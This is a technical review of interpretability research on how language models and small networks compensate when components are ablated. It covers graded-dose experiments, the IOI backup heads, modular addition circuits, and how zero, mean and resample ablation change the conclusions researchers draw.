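Deleting a component gives a researcher only two states to compare, which is too few to show how a later component responds. In the toy model, the self-repairing function contributes nothing when $x = u$ and the full $u$ for any other value of $x$. The function $f = u - x$ gives the same results in the two states, zero when $x = u$ and $u$ when $x = 0$, but its output is proportional to what is missing. If a researcher sets $x$ to half of $u$, the self-repairing function supplies all of $u$ and the proportional function supplies half of it.

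Ahmad and colleagues therefore replaced deletion with a graded change in their true-or-false task. They call the one or two neurons that carry most of the verdict the core. For each pair of matching true and false statements, they set a core neuron's activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

where $m$ is the average of its activations on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. They call $\lambda$ the dose. Suppose the neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 0 on its false partner. Then $m = 2$ and $\Delta = -4$. At $\lambda = 1$ the activation is 4, as in the intact model. At $\lambda = 0$ it is 2, which favours neither verdict, and at $\lambda = -1$ it is 0, the value for the opposite verdict. Zero, mean and resample ablation also put the activation somewhere on this scale, but the researcher doesn't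 choose where.

The researchers held the core at a given dose and measured the contribution $E$ of each later direction. They replaced the direction's activation with its activation on the partner statement, where they held the core at the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the correct verdict's lead in logits fell. $E$ is positive if the direction supports the correct verdict and negative if it opposes it.

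Between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = -1$, the contributions roughly followed a straight line, which Ahmad and colleagues call an affine law:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

The intercept $\text{own}_r$ is direction $r$'s contribution when the core's signal is zero, and the slope $\gamma_r$ measures how that contribution changes with the signal. As the core's signal weakens, a direction with a positive slope contributes less, because it passes the signal on, and is called a relay. A direction with a negative slope contributes more and is called a counterweight.

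The table gives the fitted values for four neurons, averaged over true and false statements:

| Neuron | own | γ | Intact (λ = 1) | No signal (λ = 0) | Reversed (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, 23.8972 | −0.015 | −0.032 | −0.047 | −0.015 | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 27.13033 | −1.790 | −1.162 | −2.952 | −1.790 | −0.628 |
| Mistral-7B, 24.4907 | +0.095 | −0.093 | +0.002 | +0.095 | +0.188 |
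| Mistral-7B, 24.5072 | +0.070 | +0.042 | +0.112 | +0.070 | +0.028 |

The Llama neuron opposes the verdict in the intact model and supports it once the core's signal is reversed. The Qwen neuron opposes the verdict at all three doses, but removing the core's signal still raises its contribution by 1.162, which would count as repair. Neuron 24.4907 in Mistral is a relay, but a deletion experiment would make it look like an idle backup because it contributes almost nothing in the intact model and supports the verdict when the signal weakens.

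Counterweights differ greatly in how much they restore. When the core's signal was fully reversed in Gemma-2-9B, removing one counterweight's response reduced the model's remaining lead on true statements by 31%. In the same test, removing the response of the Llama neuron in the table reduced that model's lead by less than 2%.

Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the change in a counterweight's contribution in the cases that Ahmad and colleagues checked. It also can't explain the Llama neuron's switch from opposition to support, because multiplying by a positive factor doesn't change a contribution's sign. Ahmad and colleagues swapped in the opposite signal, which need not shorten the residual stream, so their check does not apply to ordinary deletion.

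### How strong the evidence for the law is

In these terms, 52 of the 81 later components in the true-or-false task are counterweights and 16 are relays. The researchers fitted each line to three doses (1, 0 and −1), then ran the models at doses of ½ and −½ to test the line's predictions. The lines explained from 65% of the variance in Mistral to 91% in Llama, and the typical error was at most 9% of a direction's range.

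The new doses lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve might have predicted them well. Joining the nearest measured points and fitting a curve with a quadratic term both gave better predictions than the fitted line. The true responses must therefore bend slightly, though allowing for this hardly changed the slopes. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the test shows a smooth response that a line approximates, not that a straight line is the right form.

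The averaging is a more serious problem for the claim that nothing switches on. Each data point is a mean over roughly 500 pairs of statements. If a neuron switched on abruptly but at a different dose for each statement, the average would still rise smoothly. Results for individual statements could rule this out, but the published fits use averages.

Ahmad and colleagues have separate evidence that the responses reflect fixed wiring. They calculated from the weights alone how closely the direction the core writes to matches the directions each later component reads from. Components with closer matches tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. The match does not predict a slope's sign or exact size. It also correlates about as strongly with how much a component contributes in the intact model, so it isn't specific to compensation.

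The law also has a narrow scope. Nearly all the evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer. The researchers left out components whose weights have no clear link to words about truth, and these might respond differently. Beyond $\lambda = -1$, most responses level off and the line no longer fits.

### The law applied to the IOI heads

To test the law on a task and a set of components that they had not chosen, Ahmad and colleagues turned to the IOI circuit. They used pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged, and took name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. At $\lambda = -1$, these two heads promote "John" where they would normally promote "Mary". Ten heads of the circuit lie in later layers and could respond:

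| Head | Role in the circuit | Slope | Follows the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | See below | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
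| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

Seven of the ten heads followed the law, all with negative slopes. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no reliable response. Head 11.10 had a curved response, apparently because it reads the core's signal largely through head 10.7. Its response became nearly straight when the researchers controlled head 10.7 along with the core. (Ahmad and colleagues label head 11.6 a backup, but it isn't one of the eight backups that Wang and colleagues identified.)

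Head 10.7 has by far the steepest slope, as expected from copy suppression. The law explains the backups less well. Of the heads in this table, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behaved most like name movers in the intact model, so they are the best candidates for spare name movers, if any exist. Yet they have the three shallowest slopes, and the graded swap hardly changed them.

Calling all seven heads counterweights can also mislead. The formal definition requires only a negative slope, which means that a head contributes more as the core's signal weakens, whether or not it opposed the right answer beforehand. The definition therefore includes head 10.0, a name mover that supports the right answer in the intact model.

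As a control, the researchers examined ten heads in earlier layers, which the swap can't reach, and found no reliable slopes. This result is somewhat fragile, because when they refitted the lines without the intact model's data, one unreachable head appeared to respond and two reachable heads no longer did.

### Whether the backups are dormant or already active

Gong and colleagues describe the IOI backups as dormant until the name movers are ablated. Ahmad and colleagues describe the same behaviour as the release of an opposition already present in the intact model. The two accounts are based on different measurements, so they may be compatible despite appearing to conflict.

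Gong and colleagues compared a model with and without its name movers. They call a head perfectly dormant if ablating it changes nothing while the name movers are present, so the term describes the head's effect in one state. Ahmad and colleagues measured how a head's contribution changes as the name movers' signal changes. That contribution can change steeply with the signal even if the head contributes nothing in the intact model. Neuron 24.4907 in Mistral nearly fits this pattern.

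The example that Gong and colleagues use to prove that a backup can be hidden also fits both descriptions. In their formula, the backup supplies $1 - q$ of the missing signal, where $q$ is 1 with the main heads present and 0 without them. If we let $q$ vary smoothly and treat it as the dose $\lambda$, the backup's contribution is $1 - \lambda$, a straight line with intercept 1 and slope −1. A perfectly dormant backup can therefore follow the affine law exactly.

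Together, the eight real backups already favour the right answer before the ablation, so they are not perfectly dormant. The architecture rules out any recruitment of two of them, 9.0 and 9.7. They are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and an earlier layer than 10.0, so their outputs can't change when a researcher removes all three. Their effect on the answer can grow only through rescaling or through the way later components respond.

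"Already active" also needs a precise meaning. An ablation changes no weights, so the wiring for every response to it, even an abrupt switch, exists beforehand. Ahmad and colleagues make the stronger claim that the response is proportional to the lost signal. The backups respond more as more name movers are removed, which supports a graded response, but a few large steps averaged over many prompts can't establish that the response is linear.

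The slopes of the six backups in the table add up to about 0.26, which is roughly how much their combined contribution should rise when the core's signal goes from its normal level to neutral. Gong and colleagues measured a much larger rise of 1.11. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the graded swap adjusted two name movers while Gong and colleagues zeroed three, and the two studies used different prompts and measures of contribution. Zeroing also removes the part of a name mover's output that is the same whichever name is right. The backups may respond to the loss of that part, or to the loss of head 10.0, and the graded swap tested neither possibility.

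A researcher could settle most of this by reducing the output of all three name movers in small steps, with the scaling factors frozen, and recording each backup's contribution on every prompt separately. The contribution of a dormant head that switches on would stay flat and then jump, while that of a head with a proportional response would change steadily from the first step. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 would be the most informative to test, because they resemble name movers and barely responded to the graded swap.

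### Why models would have these responses

Dropout can't be the only cause, since the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and shows similar compensation. To McGrath and colleagues, a model trained this way appears to waste the capacity it uses to withstand the loss of a layer.

McGrath and colleagues offer a conjecture they call natural dropout. Training repeatedly adjusts all the weights, and an adjustment might occasionally break a working component. A network that could tolerate such breaks would keep making good predictions while it recovered, so training might favour tolerance even without deliberate dropout. They give no evidence that components break in this way. A researcher could look for such breaks by saving a model at short intervals during training and checking whether heads suddenly stop contributing and whether other heads then take over.

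They also mention superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. They say only that others have suggested it as a cause.

Rushing and Nanda discuss a broader explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a provisional estimate of the next token, and each layer updates it to reduce the error. Several heads may be able to do the same task. An early component signals that the task is needed, and the first capable head does it and marks it as done. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal remains and a later head does the task instead. Self-repair would then be a by-product of how the layers normally divide the work, not a mechanism that exists to protect the model from damage.

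The hypothesis predicts that a head should contribute less when its input already contains what it would add. To test this, Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to its own input and ran the head again. The direct effect of head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium fell, and it fell further when they added three or five times the output. They call such heads self-repressing. The decline resembles the negative slopes that Ahmad and colleagues found, although here the head responds to its own output. Other heads contributed more after receiving their own output, which the hypothesis does not predict.

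The IOI backups also partly fit the idea, because they move names in other text and when they receive the stream that the name movers normally read. But some tasks depend on heads acting in a particular order. For example, the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name rely on earlier heads to detect the repetition and later heads to use the result. Rushing and Nanda doubt that many layers could each carry out such a step, and suggest that some work is too complex or too basic for the model to do iteratively.

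If much of the apparent repair is anti-erasure, there is less robustness to explain, but researchers still need to explain why a model would lower the logit of its own prediction. Wang and colleagues speculated that negative name movers protect against overconfident mistakes. A component that did this would be useful on every ordinary input, and would reduce the damage from an ablation only as a side effect. Researchers could test this idea by removing the suppressing components from an otherwise intact model and checking whether its confidence in wrong answers rises.

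## The view that robustness and algorithmic unity are separate properties

Even if networks never repaired themselves, it might still be a mistake to infer how many procedures a network runs from how it responds to ablation. Its robustness to losing components could be a separate property. If the two vary independently, neither a collapse in performance nor a gradual decline is evidence about the number of procedures.

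*Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to stating this view explicitly. They trained networks on one arithmetic task and concluded that the training method changes robustness "without changing the learned algorithm". This conclusion covers only networks that run an algorithm. One can argue from other researchers' results that heuristic ensembles can also be fragile or robust.

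Toy networks A and B are a fragile and a robust algorithm. Network C is a fairly robust ensemble, and adding one component that feeds all its rules makes it fragile. Trained networks offer rough counterparts:

| | Fragile | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Single algorithm | A small transformer that does modular addition does worse than guessing without its attention heads | Another modular addition network keeps 83% accuracy without its two strongest frequencies |
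| Heuristic ensemble | Llama3-8B's arithmetic rules should fail together without the few heads that deliver the operands | Llama3-8B loses 29 points of accuracy, on average, without one type of rule |

The fragile ensemble is a prediction, and the other three are measurements.

### Adding numbers as angles

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 gives 37, because the count starts again after 112. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and worked out how it answered the rest. Its procedure is as follows:

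1. Turn each number into an angle, $w_k a$ and $w_k b$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and store the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. Combine these values with the trigonometric addition formulas to get the sine and cosine of $w_k(a+b)$.
3. For each possible answer $c$, compute $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$.
4. Repeat this at several frequencies $k$ and add up the results.

The logit of answer $c$ is then approximately

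$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a + b - c))$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of frequency $k$. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, so every term is largest at the right answer. The network used five of the 56 available frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and the formula accounted for 95% of the variance in its logits. Most of its neurons worked at a single frequency.

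It counts as a single algorithm because the network applies the same steps, at the same frequencies, to every pair of numbers. The algorithm also contains five parallel versions of those steps, much as network B contains two copies of its chain.

### What happens when frequencies are removed

Nanda and colleagues measured damage by the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Assigning equal probability to 113 answers gives a loss of about 4.7.

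| Removed | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00000024 |
| One key frequency | A "significant increase", shown in a chart |
| Everything except the key frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| The ten directions that carry the five key frequencies | 5.27 |
| The attention heads | 24.3 |

The network therefore depends on its key frequencies and performs slightly better without the rest. In four more training runs, each network used three or four key frequencies, and removing all of them gave losses of 6.5 to 11.

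An increase from such a low starting point does not necessarily mean many wrong answers. If the loss rose ten-thousandfold, to 0.0024, the network would still give the right answer a probability of 99.8%.

The same calculation on a clock with seven hours shows why one frequency can be dispensable. There are only three distinct frequencies, and each has a weight of 1 in this example:

| Frequencies left | Score of the right answer | Score of the best wrong answer | Lead |
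|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 3 | −0.50 | 3.50 |
| Two | 2 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| One | 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the network calculated exactly, its accuracy would stay at 100% until the last frequency was removed, then drop to chance. A trained network follows the same procedure less precisely, so it starts to make mistakes as the correct answer's lead shrinks, and its accuracy declines gradually.

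Sager and colleagues measured such a decline in a different network, which added numbers modulo 31 and had 15 frequencies available. They removed frequencies from its input weights, strongest first. Accuracy fell to 83% without the top two, 44% without the top four, 19% without the top six and 2% without the top ten. Someone who inferred the algorithm from this decline alone would classify the network as a heuristic ensemble.

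Nanda and colleagues removed single frequencies directly from their network's logits. Any robustness to losing a frequency in that test is passive redundancy rather than self-repair, because no component comes after the logits that could compensate. The network also had no LayerNorm, so no rescaling step could have made up for the loss.

### Why the network uses several frequencies

One frequency would be enough if the network could calculate exactly, but a single frequency scores some wrong answers almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, each step around the clock turns the angle by 14/113 of a circle, so eight steps make almost a full turn. An answer that is off by eight therefore scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. Adding the scores from the two frequencies puts that answer far below the right one, and further frequencies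 lower the scores of other wrong answers.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how single neurons contribute. They trained a network with 512 neurons to add modulo 23, and analysed a simplified version in which each neuron squares its input. Given the numbers $x$ and $y$, a neuron with frequency $\omega$ and phase $\phi$ adds to the logit of answer $j$ an amount proportional to

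$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\right)\left[\cos(\omega(x+y-j)) + 2\cos(\omega j + 2\phi) + \cos(\omega(x+y+j) + 4\phi)\right]$$

Only the first term in the brackets points to the right answer. The other two depend on the phase and cancel when neurons with the same frequency have evenly spread phases. He et al. call this "majority-voting", since each neuron's output is like a noisy vote and the noise averages out.

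When all 11 frequencies are equally represented and $x$ and $y$ differ, the total score, in suitable units, is 10.5 for the right answer, 4.75 for $2x$ and $2y$, and −1 for every other answer. In the paper's comparisons, a given number of neurons gave the right answer the largest lead over wrong answers when they were spread evenly over frequencies and phases.

The spread of frequencies also arises without any pressure to keep spares. In He and colleagues' account, frequencies compete within each neuron during training, and the winner tends to be the one that starts out largest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights. Because the starting weights are random, different neurons end up with different frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) likewise reports that 1,024 neurons trained on a 15-number version of the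 task each kept one frequency, and that the frequencies were about equally common.

The task does not fix the number of frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that any choice of non-zero frequencies is sufficient if the phases are random and the network is wide enough. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), a network whose inputs were built from three waves of different strengths learned the strongest wave first. A recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another, also used only a few frequencies in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025).

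On this evidence, networks use several frequencies because that gives better answers in normal operation, and the tolerance to damage is a by-product.

The formula from He and colleagues also creates a problem for researchers who infer separate rules from selective damage. The factor in front of the brackets depends on the difference between the two numbers being added. For a neuron at the lowest frequency modulo 23, it is about 0.98 for 5 + 6 and about 0.005 for 5 + 16. Removing such neurons would therefore reduce support for the right answer about 200 times as much for 5 + 6 as for 5 + 16. This means that damage to a single procedure can be concentrated on some inputs, as it would be with an ensemble of rules.

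### One algorithm with different degrees of robustness

Sager and colleagues changed how widely a network spreads a computation and checked whether the computation stayed the same. They used networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. In ordinary training, a neuron's weights grow in response to a learning signal, while weight decay steadily shrinks them. If the signal is weak, the weights shrink until the neuron has little effect, and about 84 of the 256 first-layer neurons ended up nearly unused.

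The researchers then rescaled the learning signals so that every neuron in that layer received one of the same strength. To measure the result, they computed an effective number of neurons from the size $a_j$ of each neuron's outgoing weights:

$$\text{effective number} = \frac{\left(\sum_j a_j\right)^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

Four neurons with weights of size 1, 1, 0 and 0 have an effective number of 2. The rescaling raised the effective number from 154 to 254, which changed how the network responded to damage:

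| Measure | Ordinary training | Equalised signals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when intact | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Neurons removed before accuracy falls below 50%, most damaging first | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons removable with accuracy above 90%, smallest weights first | 62% | 20% |
| Accuracy without the two strongest frequencies | 83% | 91% |
| Accuracy without the four strongest frequencies | 44% | 73% |

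The network with equalised signals withstands the targeted removal of neurons much better than the ordinary network, and it also withstands random removal better. But the ordinary network does better when the researchers remove the neurons with the smallest weights first, because many of its neurons do almost nothing. Which network is more robust therefore depends on the order of removal.

Switching to equalised signals also changed a network that had already learned the task. The effective share of neurons in use rose from 60% to over 95% within 300 passes through the training data, while accuracy stayed above 98%, and the effects of removing single neurons became more even.

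The evidence that the algorithm stayed the same is good but incomplete. In both kinds of network, the trigonometric part of the logits alone classified every held-out pair correctly. The researchers also ruled out the "pizza" algorithm, another known way of adding angles. However, the trigonometric formula explained only 57% of the variance in the logits of the ordinary network and 42% in the other, compared with 95% for Nanda and colleagues' transformer. The unexplained part had little in common between training runs, so it probably isn't a second shared procedure, but it could still affect how a network responds to damage.

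### Heuristics with a shared input

An ensemble of rules can be fragile if all the rules depend on the same few components. In Llama3-8B, the neurons that apply arithmetic rules act at the last position in the prompt, the equals sign, and depend on a few attention heads to bring the operands there. Nikankin and colleagues found that each of these heads copies information from one position, either an operand or the operator.

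If a researcher disabled every head that copies the second operand of "226 − 68 =", the neurons would receive only the information that something is subtracted from 226. The rule for an even first operand could still apply, but the rule for results between 150 and 180 could not. If the first operand were also missing, hardly any rule could apply correctly, and accuracy would collapse even though the neurons that hold the rules were intact.

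Measurements in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, suggest how narrow this bottleneck is. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, ran the model on one sum and inserted attention outputs from a run on another. Inserting the outputs of 20 heads had 84% of the effect of inserting those of all 448. They identified 11 of the 20 as mainly carrying the operands to the last position.

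This experiment measured what the heads could restore, so it doesn't show exactly how much damage removing them would do. Other heads might compensate for a partial removal.

The modular addition transformer has the same kind of bottleneck. It must also bring two numbers to the position of the equals sign, and it fails badly when a researcher removes all four of its attention heads. This failure shows that the network needs its inputs, as any procedure does.

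### Whether language models add with rules or with angles

The examples so far are based on the assumption that Llama3-8B uses an ensemble of heuristics, but Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition in similar models as a single procedure. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nikankin and colleagues had studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, a close relative of Llama3.1-8B.

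Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number $a$ partly as a straight line and partly as positions on four circles:

$$a, \quad \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right), \quad \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right) \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

The circle with $T = 10$ tracks the last digit, and the one with $T = 2$ tracks whether the number is even. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, so the researchers call the whole representation a generalised helix.

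To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the internal state at that number. Inserting the state from the right number raised the right answer's logit by up to 8.34, and inserting only the helix fitted to that state raised it by up to 7.21. The largest increase was 6.13 with a general-purpose summary that had the same number of dimensions, and 3.09 with a polynomial fit.

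"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that GPT-J adds $a$ and $b$ in three stages. Attention heads move the helices that represent the two numbers to the last position, MLP layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for $a+b$, and layers 19 to 27 convert that helix into an answer. The paper calls this the Clock algorithm, after the procedure in the modular addition transformer.

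The two accounts may describe the same neurons at different levels. Suppose a neuron's input is $\cos(2\pi(a+b-3)/10)$. This equals 1 when the sum $a+b$ ends in 3, about 0.81 when it ends in 2 or 4, and 0.31 or less otherwise. If the neuron activates when its input exceeds 0.5, Nikankin and colleagues' method could assign it the rule "the result ends in 2, 3 or 4". Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe the neuron as responding to the sum's position on a circle with period 10, and both descriptions would be accurate.

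When researchers kept the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons and mean-ablated the rest, the model still completed 80% of the prompts. They then replaced the inputs of the important neurons with fitted lines and waves, and the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values. Many of the neurons that look like separate rules could therefore be reading a common representation.

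The accounts differ over how the network reaches its answer. In the heuristic account, many unrelated rules together produce it, whereas in the Clock account the network first forms a shared representation of the sum, which neurons that respond to the result would only read out. Nobody has settled this. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$, and they allow that the Clock may be "one method of an ensemble". The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models. Nikankin and colleagues accept that earlier findings of periodic number features are significant, but regard them as part of a more complex mechanism.

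The range of numbers also matters. In GPT-J, the linear part of the number representation jumps at 100, which suggests the model represents three-digit numbers differently. A procedure that works only below 100 would be a fairly narrow algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues used larger numbers and all four operations, so some of the disagreement may come from the choice of prompts.

This uncertainty affects the table of four combinations. If the Clock account turns out to be right for Llama3-8B, both of the model's entries move from the row for ensembles to the row for algorithms. They would move without any change in the ablation results, which are consistent with either classification.

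### Brain lesions and double dissociation

Neuropsychologists had a similar argument about brain injuries. In a double dissociation, one patient has trouble reading abstract words such as "truth" but reads concrete ones such as "spoon" much better, and another shows the opposite pattern. The traditional conclusion is that the brain handles the two kinds of word in separate modules.

Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, produced a double dissociation between concrete and abstract words in an artificial network with no separate modules for them. The network read all words through the same connections, some running forward from spelling to meaning and others looping back to refine the meaning. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the loops and depended less on the forward connections. Damage to the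 forward connections therefore mainly harmed abstract words, and damage to the loops mainly harmed concrete ones. Random damage to either set could also produce either deficit.

The damage reflected a real difference in the roles of the two sets of connections, but it would be a mistake to match those roles to the two kinds of word. Researchers who ablate neurons and find that accuracy falls more on some sums than on others risk making the same mistake.

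Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and attributes them to the ordinary spread of results, with the most lopsided cases at either end of a bell curve. Someone who tries hundreds of ablations and reports the two most striking ones could likewise mistake chance variation for evidence of separate mechanisms. Nikankin and colleagues reduced this risk by assigning neurons to rules before ablating them.

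### Gene knockouts

An organism can lose a gene without obvious harm. In yeast, only 20% of protein-coding genes are essential for growth in the laboratory, according to the review *Genetic compensation*. This is partly because other genes have overlapping functions. If a cell process survives the loss of one gene, a biologist would not conclude from this that the process consists of many loose heuristics.

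Some compensation is a response to the loss, as in self-repair. *Beyond Mendelian Inheritance* describes a case in zebrafish where two ways of disabling one gene gave opposite impressions of its importance. When researchers blocked the production of the gene's protein, the embryos developed severe defects in their blood vessels, but fish with a mutation in the gene developed working blood vessels and could reproduce. Blocking the protein had less effect on the mutants than on normal embryos. This suggests that the mutants had developed by another route and that the severe defects in normal embryos were not just a side effect of the blocking method.

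A response to a loss does not always restore what was lost. *Exon-dependent transcriptional adaptation by exon-junction complex proteins Y14/RNP-4 and MAGOH/MAG-1* notes that zebrafish without a working copy of the gene *vegfaa* make more use of a related gene, *vegfab*, yet their blood vessels remain underdeveloped. Attention heads that contribute more after an ablation may likewise fail to restore the lost function.

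The comparison with networks is limited because an embryo can change which genes it uses as it grows, whereas an ablated network keeps the same weights and can respond only through connections it already has. The zebrafish cases support the view that dispensability and mechanism are different questions, but they can't show how often the two coincide in language models.

### Whether robustness is still evidence

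Examples of all four combinations show that neither a network's robustness nor its algorithm determines the other, but the two may still be statistically dependent. Height is evidence about weight even though some short people are heavier than some tall people. A defender of ablation tests can therefore accept every example above and still argue that a gradual decline in performance under ablation makes a heuristic ensemble more likely.

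Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

$$\frac{P(\text{ensemble} \mid \text{gradual})}{P(\text{algorithm} \mid \text{gradual})} = \frac{P(\text{ensemble})}{P(\text{algorithm})} \times \frac{P(\text{gradual} \mid \text{ensemble})}{P(\text{gradual} \mid \text{algorithm})}$$

Suppose a researcher thinks the two structures are equally likely before the test. If 80% of ensembles and 40% of algorithms decline gradually, seeing a gradual decline raises the probability of an ensemble from 50% to 67%. If 80% of algorithms also decline gradually, the probability stays at 50%.

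There is some reason to expect ablation to affect an algorithm and an ensemble differently, because an ensemble can often absorb a loss that an algorithm survives only if it has duplicate steps. But modular addition networks develop parallel versions of their procedure through ordinary training, so duplication may be common. The choice of components to remove also matters. Removing the heads that deliver the operands should cause a collapse under either structure, so that collapse is very weak evidence for one over the other.

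Nobody has measured these percentages for language models. An estimate would require many networks with known algorithms, trained in similar ways and damaged to a similar extent. Sager and colleagues come closest, but all the networks in their main comparison run the same algorithm, so they can show only how much robustness varies within one kind of structure. Chater, a cognitive scientist, reached a similar position on brain lesions. He rejects double dissociation as a general method for uncovering structure, but thinks each case can still count as evidence, judged on its merits alongside other experiments and models.

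## How zero, mean and resample ablation change the verdict

The ablation method also affects how often algorithms and ensembles decline gradually. A head that looks indispensable when a researcher replaces its output with zeros can look dispensable when the researcher uses an average instead. The results also depend on the size of the ablated component and how researchers score the output. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method.

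### What each replacement removes

Suppose an attention head writes a constant 10 plus a signal, which is +1 when the right answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John". Zero ablation removes both the constant and the signal. Mean ablation over an equal mix of the two kinds of sentence replaces the output with 10, which removes only the signal. Resample ablation replaces the output with the head's output on another sentence, called the donor, which is either 11 or 9. This leaves the signal intact if the donor has the same answer and reverses it if the donor has the other answer.

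The damage depends on how the rest of the network uses these numbers. Suppose a later component produces a name only if the head's output is at least 5, so the constant acts as a switch. To choose the name, it subtracts 10 from the head's output and adds a weaker signal of +0.6 or −0.6 from a second head. It answers "Mary" if the total is positive and "John" if it is negative. For a sentence whose right answer is "Mary", the results are:

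| Replacement | Head's output | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1.6 | Mary |
| Zero | 0 | None (switch off) | No name |
| Mean | 10 | 0.6 | Mary |
| Resample, "Mary" donor | 11 | 1.6 | Mary |
| Resample, "John" donor | 9 | −0.4 | John |

Sentences about "John" give the same results with the names swapped. Accuracy is therefore 0% under zero ablation, 100% under mean ablation, and 50% under resample ablation with equal numbers of each donor. If the second head failed to send its signal on one sentence in ten, the mean-ablated network would choose at random on those sentences, and its accuracy would be about 95%. Performance would then appear to collapse under zero ablation but drop only slightly under mean ablation.

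The first result points to a single algorithm and the second to many heuristics if we use the simple inference, even though both results come from the same network. The network depends on the constant but usually works without this head's signal.

Wang and colleagues chose not to zero heads in GPT-2 small. They argue that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

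Miller and colleagues demonstrate the problem in a tiny transformer whose algorithm they knew because a compiler called Tracr had translated a program into its weights. At each position, the model outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". The model uses one connection, from the input to an attention head, only for the information it carries about position. This information is the same in every prompt, so resample ablation leaves it unchanged and the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation removes it and the connection looks essential.

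An earlier study treated the connections needed under zero ablation as the correct circuit, then tested three automated search methods based on resample ablation. The methods appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues instead counted only the connections needed under resample ablation, and adapted two of the methods to test connections rather than whole components. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether keeping track of position is part of the task.

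### How far each replacement is from normal

The head in the example never writes a number below 9, so zero is far outside its normal range. It never writes the average, 10, either, but 10 is close to its usual values. Resampled values are all real outputs of the head, though they may conflict with what the rest of the network has computed from the current prompt.

A large departure from normal can change the final rescaling of the residual stream, which divides by the stream's length. Rushing and Nanda compared the three replacements on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. They counted how often rescaling amplified the remaining logits:

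| Replacement | Tokens on which rescaling amplified the logits |
|---|---|
| Resample | 90.66% |
| Mean | 98.75% |
| Zero | 100% |

The percentages measure how often the amplification happened, not how large it was, and they come from a head chosen because it shows the effect well. Zero-ablating another last-layer head in the same model sometimes raised the right token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token. No attention or MLP layer could have responded, so rescaling alone more than made up for the loss, though zeroing does not affect every head this strongly.

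Zero ablation can exaggerate a head's importance by removing a constant that later components depend on, or hide the head's contribution by amplifying everything else. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation or freezing the rescaling factor at its value from the intact run.

### Choosing the reference set

Mean ablation requires the researcher to choose a reference set of inputs to average over. The average keeps whatever is the same across those inputs and removes whatever varies.

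Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, in which no name occurs twice. This removes the signal that a name is repeated, which the model needs to solve the task, but keeps more general information, such as the fact that a name should come next. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences, such as the one about Mary and John, would have preserved the repetition signal, because every such sentence repeats a name and a head that signals repetition would do so in all of them.

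They also took a separate average for each of their 15 sentence templates. The fifth word might be a verb in one template and a name in another, so averaging across templates would blur grammatical information unrelated to finding the right name.

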